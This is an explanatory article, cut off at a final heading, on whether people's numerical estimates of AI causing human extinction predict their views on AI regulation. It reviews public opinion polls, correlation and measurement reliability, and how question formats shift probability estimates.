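# Do unreliable probability estimates hide a link between AI extinction beliefs and policy views?

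## Extinction estimates and why they might predict policy views

An extinction estimate is the probability that a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction. People in the AI industry usually call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but some mean the death of everyone, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Prominent people's estimates vary widely. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, at above zero, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, at 10–25%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book arguing that nobody would survive superhuman AI, at more than 95%.

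Researchers now ask both AI specialists and the general public how likely AI is to cause human extinction. People's answers should presumably track their policy views, such as whether they support or oppose regulation, a pause in development or more money for safety research. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everybody ought to want stricter rules than someone who thinks the chance is 0.1%. If the two wanted much the same policies, that would need explaining.

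It is unsettled whether people's numerical estimates of AI extinction risk predict their policy views. No published study appears to have correlated the two and then corrected for error in the estimates, so a weak link is possible but not established.

### The figures in public argument

People quote extinction estimates as if they were measurements. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". His former colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, people were conflating the two remarks. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) applies the estimate to "this decade", while the article itself says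 "within the next decade", a difference of about six years. Shendruk, who was attacking the number, also took it to mean by 2030. Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which has drawn more than 29,000 signatures, drops the "greater than" from its title and attributes one man's estimate to a group of insiders.

The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* reports that Democrats and Republicans called for action after the two warnings, though President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Earlier in the year, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced an extinction estimate into the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to halt the building of new data centers. The findings cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had spoken of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI would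 wipe humanity out. In an interview covered by Fortune, Hinton gave the same 10–20% chance of AI systems taking over, but called it a "wild guess". He later told CNN, as Scribner reports, that anybody who gives such a probability is just going by gut feeling.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because there are no past AI extinctions to calculate it from. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) wonders whether exchanging these figures starts the serious conversation about regulation or avoids it.

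These objections are about whether extinction estimates are reliable forecasts. Even an unreliable forecast could be a good guide to the views of the person who gives it. Someone who says 50% may have no grounds for that number, but may still be much more frightened than someone who says 1%, and vote accordingly.

### Probability times loss

The case for expecting a link comes down to a multiplication. Expected harm is the probability of a loss times the size of the loss. Count the loss in lives and take a world population of 8 billion:

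- at 20%, the expected harm is 0.20 × 8 billion = 1.6 billion deaths;
- at 0.1%, it is 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million deaths.

Both figures are weights for comparing choices, not forecasts of how many people will die, since extinction either happens or it doesn't. Suppose a strict law would remove one tenth of the extinction risk. The law would save an expected 160 million lives by the estimate of the person at 20%, and 800,000 by the estimate of the person at 0.1%. Its harms, such as slower growth or later medical discoveries, are the same in both cases. If those harms are equivalent to losing between 800,000 and 160 million lives, the first person should support the law and the second should oppose it.

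That reasoning assumes that both people care about the loss equally, believe the law would work equally well and agree on its cost. The cost also has to fall between their two limits. If it is below both, both people should support the law, and the gap between 20% and 0.1% makes no difference to their answers.

Even a small probability of disaster can be reason enough to support strict policy. William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the US House, argued for a pause on AI development because "even a 5% chance" of certain disasters was too great, according to Common Dreams. He was talking about bioweapons, entrenched authoritarian rule and economic sabotage rather than extinction, but the same reasoning applies. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, develop it much more fully. They model a planner who acts for all of humankind, and ask how much extinction risk the planner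 would accept for faster economic growth and how much the planner would spend to avoid it. With a realistic dislike of risk, the planner spends a great deal even when the probability is low, and may prefer not to build the technology if no amount of spending can eliminate the risk. This conclusion can reverse only if people's well-being can rise without limit as they grow richer, since the gains can then outweigh the chance of losing everything. But this is an argument about what a rational planner ought to do, and survey respondents may not reason that way. If they did, many of them might already give a probability high enough that raising it further would not change their policy views. One commenter on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, made this point by saying that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies.

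### Seven people, two questions

The answers below, from seven invented people, illustrate what a "weak link" would mean. Each person gives an extinction estimate and then rates their support for strict AI regulation from 0 to 10. A month later, an interviewer asks them for the estimate again.

| Person | Estimate | Same estimate as "1 in X" | Support for strict regulation | Estimate a month later |
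|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Ben | 1% | 1 in 100 | 5 | 20% |
| Carla | 2% | 1 in 50 | 3 | 1% |
| Dev | 5% | 1 in 20 | 6 | 10% |
| Ewa | 10% | 1 in 10 | 4 | 5% |
| Finn | 20% | 1 in 5 | 8 | 2% |
| Gita | 50% | 1 in 2 | 7 | 50% |

The second and third columns hold the same information. Dividing 100 by a percentage gives the "1 in X" form. With "1 in X", a bigger number means a smaller chance, which confuses people. With percentages, anything rarer than 1 in 100 becomes a fraction of 1%, so a person who believes in a one-in-a-million chance must type 0.0001%. Getting this right takes numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, especially small probabilities. Some people offer known risks, called reference events, as a guide. The *List of p(doom) values* from the campaign group PauseAI ranks the estimates of well-known people next to BASE jumping every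 week for a year and one trigger pull in Russian roulette. The Russian roulette risk is 1 in 6, or about 17%, a little under Finn's figure.

The group's median estimate, the middle value when the estimates are in order, is Dev's 5%. The mean, the sum of the estimates divided by seven, is 12.6%. The mean is higher because the estimates are skewed, with most near the bottom and a few far above. Gita's estimate alone makes up 50 of the 88.1 points in the sum. If she had said 99%, the mean would have risen to 19.6% and the median would not have changed.

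Real answers show the same pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so two people can accurately quote a "typical" estimate and differ by a factor of three. That question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and PauseAI's list gives medians of 5% to 10% for that year's results, depending on the question's wording. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summed up the researchers' median view as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

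### Correlation

The correlation coefficient, written r, puts a number on how closely two sets of answers go together. It runs from −1 (as one goes up the other always goes down, along a straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise together exactly). For each person, take how far their estimate lies from the mean estimate and how far their support lies from the mean support, and multiply the two distances. Somebody who is above both means, or below both, adds to the total. Somebody who is above one and below the other takes away from it. Then scale the total so that it can't go beyond 1:

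r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the estimate, y is the support score, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. For the seven people, the correlation is 150.7 / √(1,921.2 × 28), or 0.65. By a common rule of thumb in social science, 0.1 is weak and 0.5 is strong, so these people's estimates predict their policy views rather well. But about half of the 150.7 comes from Gita. A correlation on raw percentages depends heavily on a few high answers. One remedy is to replace each figure with its rank, from 1 to 7, and correlate the ranks. This rank correlation is 0.79.

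### Level, order and two kinds of error

If a different question format had led all seven to give a tenth of their original figures (0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 5%), the median would have dropped from 5% to 0.5%. That would give a very different estimate of how large the public thinks the risk is. But r would still be exactly 0.65, and the respondents would still be in the same order from lowest estimate to highest. So evidence that a format shifts the median tenfold does not by itself show that the estimates are useless for predicting policy views.

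The shift by a factor of ten is a systematic error, meaning one that pushes answers in a consistent direction. It doesn't weaken the correlation because it affects everyone equally. Systematic error that affects only one kind of respondent can weaken it a great deal. If Ana, who has never thought about the subject, types 50% to mean "no idea, could go either way", and nobody else changes their answer, the correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.00. Ana is one of seven respondents, so in a survey of a thousand people it would take about 140 like her to have the same effect.

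Random error is variation in the answers that has nothing to do with the person's belief or their other answers, such as a slip, a passing mood or an arbitrary guess. The last column of the table is an example, if we assume that nobody changed their mind during the month. The seven figures are the same as before, but some now belong to different people. The median is still 5% and the mean still 12.6%, so opinion appears unchanged, but the correlation with support for regulation has fallen to 0.47. Random error in either measure shrinks a correlation towards zero on average, an effect called attenuation, although in a group this small chance can also push the correlation up. Attenuation follows a formula, so we can correct for it if we know how much random error there is.

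That quantity is a measure's reliability, the share of its variation that is not random error, from 0 to 1. One way to estimate it is to ask people the same question twice and correlate their answers. This assumes that their beliefs did not change and that their errors in the two rounds are unrelated. For the seven people, the correlation is 0.81, which seems fairly high, but it depends heavily on Gita, who said 50% both times. The rank correlation is only 0.50.

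Here, "reliable" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: a person gives the same answer each time they are asked. Somebody who answers 50% every time is perfectly reliable in this sense, whatever the real risk may be. When critics call extinction estimates unreliable, they usually mean that the estimates are likely to be wrong.

### Five explanations

If the link between extinction estimates and policy views proves weak, there are several possible explanations. The response format may determine the number, so that Finn would have answered 2% or 0.5% instead of 20% if the question had offered different options. People may use numbers in place of words, so that Dev's 5% means only that extinction could happen. Beliefs about the risk may shape the policies people want, but survey answers may be too noisy to show it. The link may also be weak in fact because people decide about regulation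 on other grounds, in which case measuring their beliefs better would not reveal a stronger one. Finally, some hold that estimates from people who have thought about the matter are sound enough, so weaknesses in the general public's answers are no reason to discard those of experts and practised forecasters.

Some of these explanations can be true together, but they don't all have the same remedy. Dev may use 5% as a figure of speech while Ben's answers are pure noise. If the problem is random error, asking each person several times and averaging the answers should reveal the link. Averaging wouldn't help if Dev's 5% and the 10% he gave a month later both meant only "possibly", or if the format pushed Finn's answers in the same direction at each interview.

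## What public surveys show about extinction estimates and policy views

To find out whether extinction estimates predict policy views, a pollster has to ask the same people for both and report how their answers are related. Most pollsters publish one percentage for people who fear extinction and another for people who want regulation, but not how many people are in both groups.

The clearest exception is an April 2023 poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities. People who thought AI extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, but the link with support for regulation was uncertain. Respondents rated the likelihood in words. The published results from Rethink Priorities, YouGov and The Argument magazine don't include a correlation between a percentage estimate and a policy view, so we can't tell from those polls whether that correlation is weak.

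### April 2023: extinction rated in words

Elsey and Moss (2023) describe the April poll in full in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. On 14 April they recruited 2,523 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and kept the 2,444 who finished and passed two attention checks. They then used a statistical model to estimate how US adults as a whole would have answered, given the country's mix of ages, incomes, party loyalties and other characteristics.

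Elsey and Moss told respondents that some technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research and that others disagreed, then asked for respondents' own views. They estimate that 51% of US adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, while 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes, 21% said no and 9% didn't know.

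Respondents rated how likely extinction was within the next 10 years and within the next 50, using a scale of phrases that started at "not at all likely". For 10 years, 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely, and for 50 years, 22% did.

Elsey and Moss then used multiple regression to estimate how support for each policy varied with expectations of extinction, holding other factors constant. These factors were the other answers about AI, such as worry and expected harm, as well as age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. A higher expectation of extinction within 50 years was associated with more support for a pause. It also tended to be associated with more support for regulation, but they describe that association as "not robust".

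This is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds, because holding worry constant removes part of the link we want to measure. Suppose Finn, one of the seven invented people, thinks extinction is likely, worries because of it, and supports regulation because he worries. Among people who worry as much as he does, extinction estimates may not predict support for regulation, even though his estimate led to his support. A plain correlation would include that indirect effect. The regulation question was also coarse, since people could only answer yes, no or don't know, and most said yes.

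Elsey and Moss's appendix has a chart of the rank correlations between all the AI questions, but their text discusses only the regressions. The correlations are based on ratings in words, so they don't settle how well percentage estimates would predict policy views.

### June 2023: extinction as a percentage

Rethink Priorities ran another Prolific poll on 2–3 June 2023, this time asking for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The sample was 2,407 US adults after exclusions. Elsey and Moss estimate a mean of 26% and a median of 15% for the US population, with about 13% of people saying exactly zero. The most common answer was about 1%. The answers are skewed, like those of the seven invented people, and Elsey and Moss recommend showing the whole distribution when reporting such figures.

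The same respondents also considered a statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. When Elsey and Moss asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

This poll collected percentages and something close to a policy view from the same 2,407 people, but the published report doesn't give the relationship between the two. Agreement with the statement is also a poor measure of policy views. As Elsey and Moss point out, people may agree that extinction risk should be a priority and still reject a particular law, or support a law without thinking AI should be a priority alongside nuclear war.

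They also wrote that people who answer in percentages don't necessarily understand what those percentages imply, and that the answers could depend heavily on the wording of the question and the response options. Experiments with "1 in X" answers have since tested that possibility. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from the audience before a public event at Harvard. That question also covered severe disempowerment and offered ranges to choose from, and people who attend an event on AI risk are not a representative sample of the public.

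### Comparing the words with the percentages

The April and June polls seem hard to reconcile at first. Elsey and Moss note in their June report that 66% of the public called extinction "not at all likely" in April, presumably when asked about the next 10 years. Two months later, half the public put the probability at about 15% or more, and only 13% put it at zero.

Much of the difference could be due to the periods covered. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov set no time limit when it asked 1,000 US citizens how likely AI was to end the human race.

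| Poll | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Next 10 years | 9% say moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Next 50 years | 22% say moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Until 2100, about 77 years | Median estimate 15% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | No limit | 44% say at least somewhat likely |

Suppose someone believes that the risk is the same every year and adds up to 15% by 2100. The annual risk r then satisfies (1 − r)⁷⁷ = 0.85, so r is about 0.21%. That adds up to about 10% over 50 years and about 2% over 10 years. This person could reasonably have answered "slightly likely" for 50 years and "not at all likely" for 10 years in April, then typed 15% in June, without contradicting themselves.

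But we don't know that people reason this way, and the polls differ in period, respondents and response format. The June respondents also read a statement that puts AI extinction next to nuclear war, which could have raised their estimates if they read it first. "Not at all likely" may cover a range of percentages, so some who chose it might have typed 1% and others 5%. A poll that asked the same people for both a phrase and a percentage at the same time would show how the two correspond.

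YouGov's figures are another reason to be cautious about verbal answers. A quarter of its respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. Only 43% were very or somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, but 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone concerned about a particular cause of extinction should also be concerned about extinction, so the general figure should be at least as high as the others. YouGov's explanation is that mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to say they're concerned.

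### Why two averages can't show a link

Take two results from the April 2023 poll: 22% of people thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 51% supported a pause. It's tempting to conclude that the 22% are among the 51%. But the same two percentages fit very different publics. For every 100 people, the possibilities include these:

| Arrangement | Pause support among the 22 who think extinction likely | Pause support among the other 78 | Correlation |
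|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who thinks it likely wants a pause | 22 (100%) | 29 (37%) | 0.52 |
| The two views are unrelated | 11 (50%) | 40 (51%) | about 0 |
| Nobody who thinks it likely wants a pause | 0 (0%) | 51 (65%) | −0.54 |

The correlations use the same formula as before, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Elsey and Moss's regression suggests that the link is positive, but the averages alone are consistent with anything from a strong positive link to a strong negative one.

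When the shares of people giving two answers in a poll add up to more than 100%, some people must have given both. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports on an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, in which 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right and more than half expected AI to destroy humanity, then more than 11% must have given both answers. This minimum doesn't show whether people who gave one answer were more or less likely than others to give the other.

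Comparing groups can be even more misleading. In the April 2023 poll, belief in extinction fell with age, but the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. YouGov also found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. In the June poll, Elsey and Moss expected the most disagreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement among people aged 18 to 24. When Elsey and Moss held age constant, belief in extinction was associated with more support for a pause among individuals. The age breakdowns alone could suggest the opposite, that fear of extinction makes people less willing to act on it. Older people presumably have other reasons for wanting AI to slow down.

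Party breakdowns don't show a clear link between extinction beliefs and policy views either. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but Democrats were more in favour of a federal regulator.

### Newer polls

Since 2023, pollsters have mostly added more averages. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had increased since March 2025. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025. Respondents may well have had jobs and schools in mind rather than extinction. Even questions that mention human extinction can be vague about its cause. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's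 effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, a phrase that could include nuclear weapons.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Jain also gives a figure that is usually missing, the 25% who thought extinction likely but did not list AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, and lets us calculate the share of voters in all four combinations of the two answers.

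| Out of 100 voters | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two issues |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI extinction likely | 2 | 25 |
| Don't say it is likely | 4 | 69 |

About 7% of the people who thought extinction likely listed AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of the rest. The correlation is 0.04, which is close to zero, though rounding in the published percentages means it could be anywhere between about −0.07 and 0.15. It could not have been very high, because only six voters listed AI. Even if all six had thought extinction likely, the correlation would have been only 0.42.

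This is the best evidence of a weak link in any of these polls, but it is about priorities. A voter can list the cost of living and healthcare as top issues and still want strict rules for AI companies. The question also had people answer "likely" instead of giving a number, so Gita, at 50%, is in the same group as somebody at 99%, and Ana and Finn may be in the same group as each other.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar gap between concern and action. It cites polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the researchers tested campaign messages on 1,063 respondents, messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they were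 looking for the most effective message. We can learn little from their test about whether people who already believe in the extinction risk want different laws.

### Views on policy are unreliable too

People's answers about policy also vary. In April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% with the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% with both the warning and critics' objections. Those differences are small, but a few days earlier, 69% had supported a pause when YouGov put the version with the warning to a separate and much larger sample, straight after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence.

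The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, a repeated survey of US adults about AI, produced a larger discrepancy. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the question was about opposing such regulation, 37% opposed it. These figures total 108%, so if the groups answering were alike, at least 8% of people would take whichever side the question named. This kind of error inflates support for every position and makes it harder to distinguish people who have a view from people who are being agreeable.

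*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) uses AIMS survey data to report that Americans saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021 and widely supported slowing it down. These overall results don't show whether the people who became more afraid are the ones who want the slowdown.

### Perceived risk as a substitute

Several studies measure the link between individuals' fear of AI and their support for regulation, but they use broader measures than an extinction estimate. In the largest, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents placed AI on a scale from 1, "always an opportunity", to 7, "always a risk". They also rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Average agreement was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in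 the US. People who saw AI as a risk supported regulation more than people who saw it as an opportunity, after accounting for demographics, knowledge of AI, ideology and trust.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked all respondents to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. A proposal aimed at people's safety was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one aimed at innovation, and the gap was substantially larger among those who saw AI as a risk. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger, as we would expect if careless answers added random error.

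*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) likewise found that support for slowing down or banning some AI development depended on perceptions of risk and on trust. People who distrusted AI companies were more supportive of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no significant association with trust in technology firms.

In a German study, the link between fear of AI and policy views depends heavily on the policy question. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, modelled responses to a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. About 70% agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. In the model, this fear accounts for only 0.4% of the variance in whether people want legal requirements for AI, but 87.7% of the variance in whether they think the European Union's AI rules are strict enough.

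The 0.4% is so small partly because 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements, and no belief can predict support very well when nearly everyone supports a measure. Combining the probabilities published by Cremaschi and colleagues gives support of about 88% among people who strongly disagreed that AI would become uncontrollable and about 91% among those who strongly agreed. Opinion was more divided on the EU's rules, which 17% of those who strongly disagreed called "not strict enough", compared with 48% of those who strongly agreed.

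The difference is real but smaller than the 87.7% figure makes it sound. Based on the published probabilities, fear explains about 9% of the variation in whether individuals answer "not strict enough". This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3, which is moderate for a link between one question about fear and one about policy.

These findings can't substitute for a correlation with extinction estimates. Someone can see AI as a risk and want it regulated because it might take their job, spread lies or watch them at work, while thinking extinction is science fiction. Elsey and Moss found in April 2023 that expecting more harm than good from AI was more strongly associated with worry than expecting extinction was. They suggest that the question about good and harm may capture people's general feeling about AI. If a general dislike of AI leads people to call it risky and to want it regulated,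 the two answers will correlate even if nobody has thought about extinction.

Measures of worry are also ambiguous. Elsey and Moss noted that people who say they are "concerned" about AI causing human extinction could mean that they think it's probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and finds that intolerable will look worried in a poll that measures concern and unconcerned in one that measures probability estimates.

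### The survey that would settle it

In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents use a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two". They then choose whether the world should accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. These options run from least to most restrictive, so a researcher with the answers could calculate a rank correlation between extinction estimates and policy views. However, the slider starts at 0%, so a respondent who barely moves it gives a very low estimate, and the result would need careful interpretation.

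The researcher would also need a second round of answers to estimate how reliable the answers are. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public opinion research on AI and found few high-quality studies that track opinion over time. It also found too little use of validated measures, which are questions that researchers have tested to check that they measure what they are supposed to.

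## The view that the question format produces the number

In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%. One view is that most people have never attached a number to this risk. They have a vague sense of how worrying it is, and when a pollster asks for a figure, they construct one from details of the question, such as the unit, the ends of the scale or the examples printed beside it, rather than reporting a belief they already held. If so, a different question would have produced a different figure, and any correlation between extinction estimates and policy views would depend partly on the questionnaire.

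The strongest evidence for this view comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. It asked one sample of people about extinction in two ways, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause it was about 600,000 times lower with one way of asking than with the other.

### One sample, two questions

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 members of the public some of the same questions. They were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

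The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director. Karger said his first thought about these figures was that the institute could have skipped the specialists and asked random people on the internet.

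The institute then asked the same sample a different question. It showed people ten reference events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | First survey | Same figure as "1 in X" | Follow-up | Ratio |
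|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two estimates for AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, differ by a factor of 600,000 (30,000,000 ÷ 50). The first makes extinction from AI 6,000 times as likely as a given person dying from lightning, and the second makes it one-hundredth as likely. The follow-up gave respondents new information about coins, lightning and presidents, but none about AI.

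A change of that size ought to matter to anyone who decides about regulation by multiplying probability by loss. A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that beliefs about what to do might vary a lot with how a researcher asks for the probability, or might not vary at all.

### Why people might take the number from the question

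There are no past AI extinctions to count, so a rate would have to come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the candidates people have offered, including the extinction of animal species and earlier upheavals such as the industrial revolution. It argues that extinction from AI would be far more unusual than even the collapse of the USSR or the Arab Spring, which forecasters treat as about as unusual as events get. Without a rate to start from, a respondent has little to go on except the question.

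The unit alone could then change people's answers a lot. People mostly see percentages used for ordinary chances, such as rain tomorrow or a candidate winning an election, and "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" might type 1% in one survey and 1 in a million in the other, and feel that they had given the same answer.

Karger suspects that many people who state a small probability can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase, a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. She apparently considered this low, although it was several times the experts' median.

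Specialists can struggle with a bare scale too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts on oesophageal cancer had to estimate many probabilities. The researchers first gave them a horizontal line marked 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts said it gave them very little to go by, and when they put several estimates on one line, they seemed to space the marks so that they looked nice. The researchers also asked them to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics, but the experts often couldn't, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Choosing between lotteries, another standard method, took too long and involved situations the experts found hard to imagine.

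This weakens the interpretation of the institute's results that 2% was what people really thought and the list of events distorted it. An empty percentage box is also a question format, and it may push answers towards the numbers people usually see with a percent sign. Neither survey gives a neutral baseline for judging the other.

### What changed between the surveys

The 600,000-fold drop can't be attributed to the "1 in X" format alone, because the institute also added reference events, which illustrated how rare a 1-in-300,000 event is. The events it chose put very small numbers in front of respondents, who may have taken them as a hint about what sort of answer to give. A list whose rarest event was dying in a car accident, a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, would also have given people some sense of probability, without suggesting that an answer in the millions was normal.

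The respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have concluded that the institute was asking again because their first answer had been too high. A control group that received the original question twice would show how much of the drop came from being asked again.

The institute later surveyed the public again, using a list of reference probabilities without the lowest ones. According to Karger, several respondents chose the lowest number on the new list. He didn't say how many. He thought they might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they might be trying to say that the risk is very low.

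Suppose Ana, the most sceptical of the seven invented people, always picks the smallest number available. If the smallest is 1 in 10 million, that is her extinction estimate. If the institute removes that option and the smallest is now 1 in 300,000, her estimate rises 33-fold, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Her estimate depends on which list she saw, and all we can learn from it about her views is that she thinks AI extinction belongs at the bottom.

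Research on the Unlikelihood Effect also suggests that seeing small probabilities can lower people's judgments. People judge an outcome less likely after they learn the probability of each way it could happen. Suppose a team can win a tournament in ten ways, each with a 4% chance. The total is 40%, but a person who reads ten small numbers may feel that the team has little hope. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for a substantial part of the effect. A small group can't explain the institute's result in the same way, because a median of 1 in 30 million means that at least half of respondents gave an answer that low or lower, though some people's answers may not have fallen.

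### An experiment to separate the causes

Testing the unit and the reference events separately requires four randomly assigned groups. The first answers in percentages without reference events, the second in percentages with them, the third in "1 in X" without them, and the fourth in "1 in X" with them. The probabilities of the events must be in the same unit as the answers, so the second group would read that the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 0.0003%. The table shows the medians we would expect under four explanations if the first and fourth groups reproduced the institute's results for AI.

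| If the drop comes from | Percentage, no events | Percentage, events | 1 in X, no events | 1 in X, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the unit | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| the events | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |
| both, equally and independently | 1 in 50 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| only the two combined | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

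The third row assumes that each change divides the estimate by the same factor, which is the square root of 600,000, or about 775. Multiplying 50 by 775 gives about 39,000.

Splitting each group that sees events in two would also test the small numbers. Half would see a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million, and half a list that stops at 1 in 100. If estimates stay near 2% with the short list but fall to one in millions with the long one, people are taking their answers from the list more than learning from it.

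To test for a link with policy views, the experiment would also have to ask everyone about regulation. Researchers could then check whether the correlation between estimates and policy views is stronger with some formats than with others. This takes far more people than comparing medians. A study would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 in one from 0.2 in another, by the usual standard of significance.

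The institute has been working on part of this problem. Its post-tournament plan, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, lists better ways of asking for low-probability forecasts among five research topics. By September 2024 the institute had begun a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator. The researchers ask about rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and check the answers against the records. Karger told Rodriguez that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that the team had heard from only a few hundred people and he didn't know whether the result would hold up.

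Karger accepts that AI extinction, for which no records exist, is a big step from there. He proposes approaching it gradually, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. That question has a base rate, but new technology could make the base rate less useful.

### Correcting people or anchoring them

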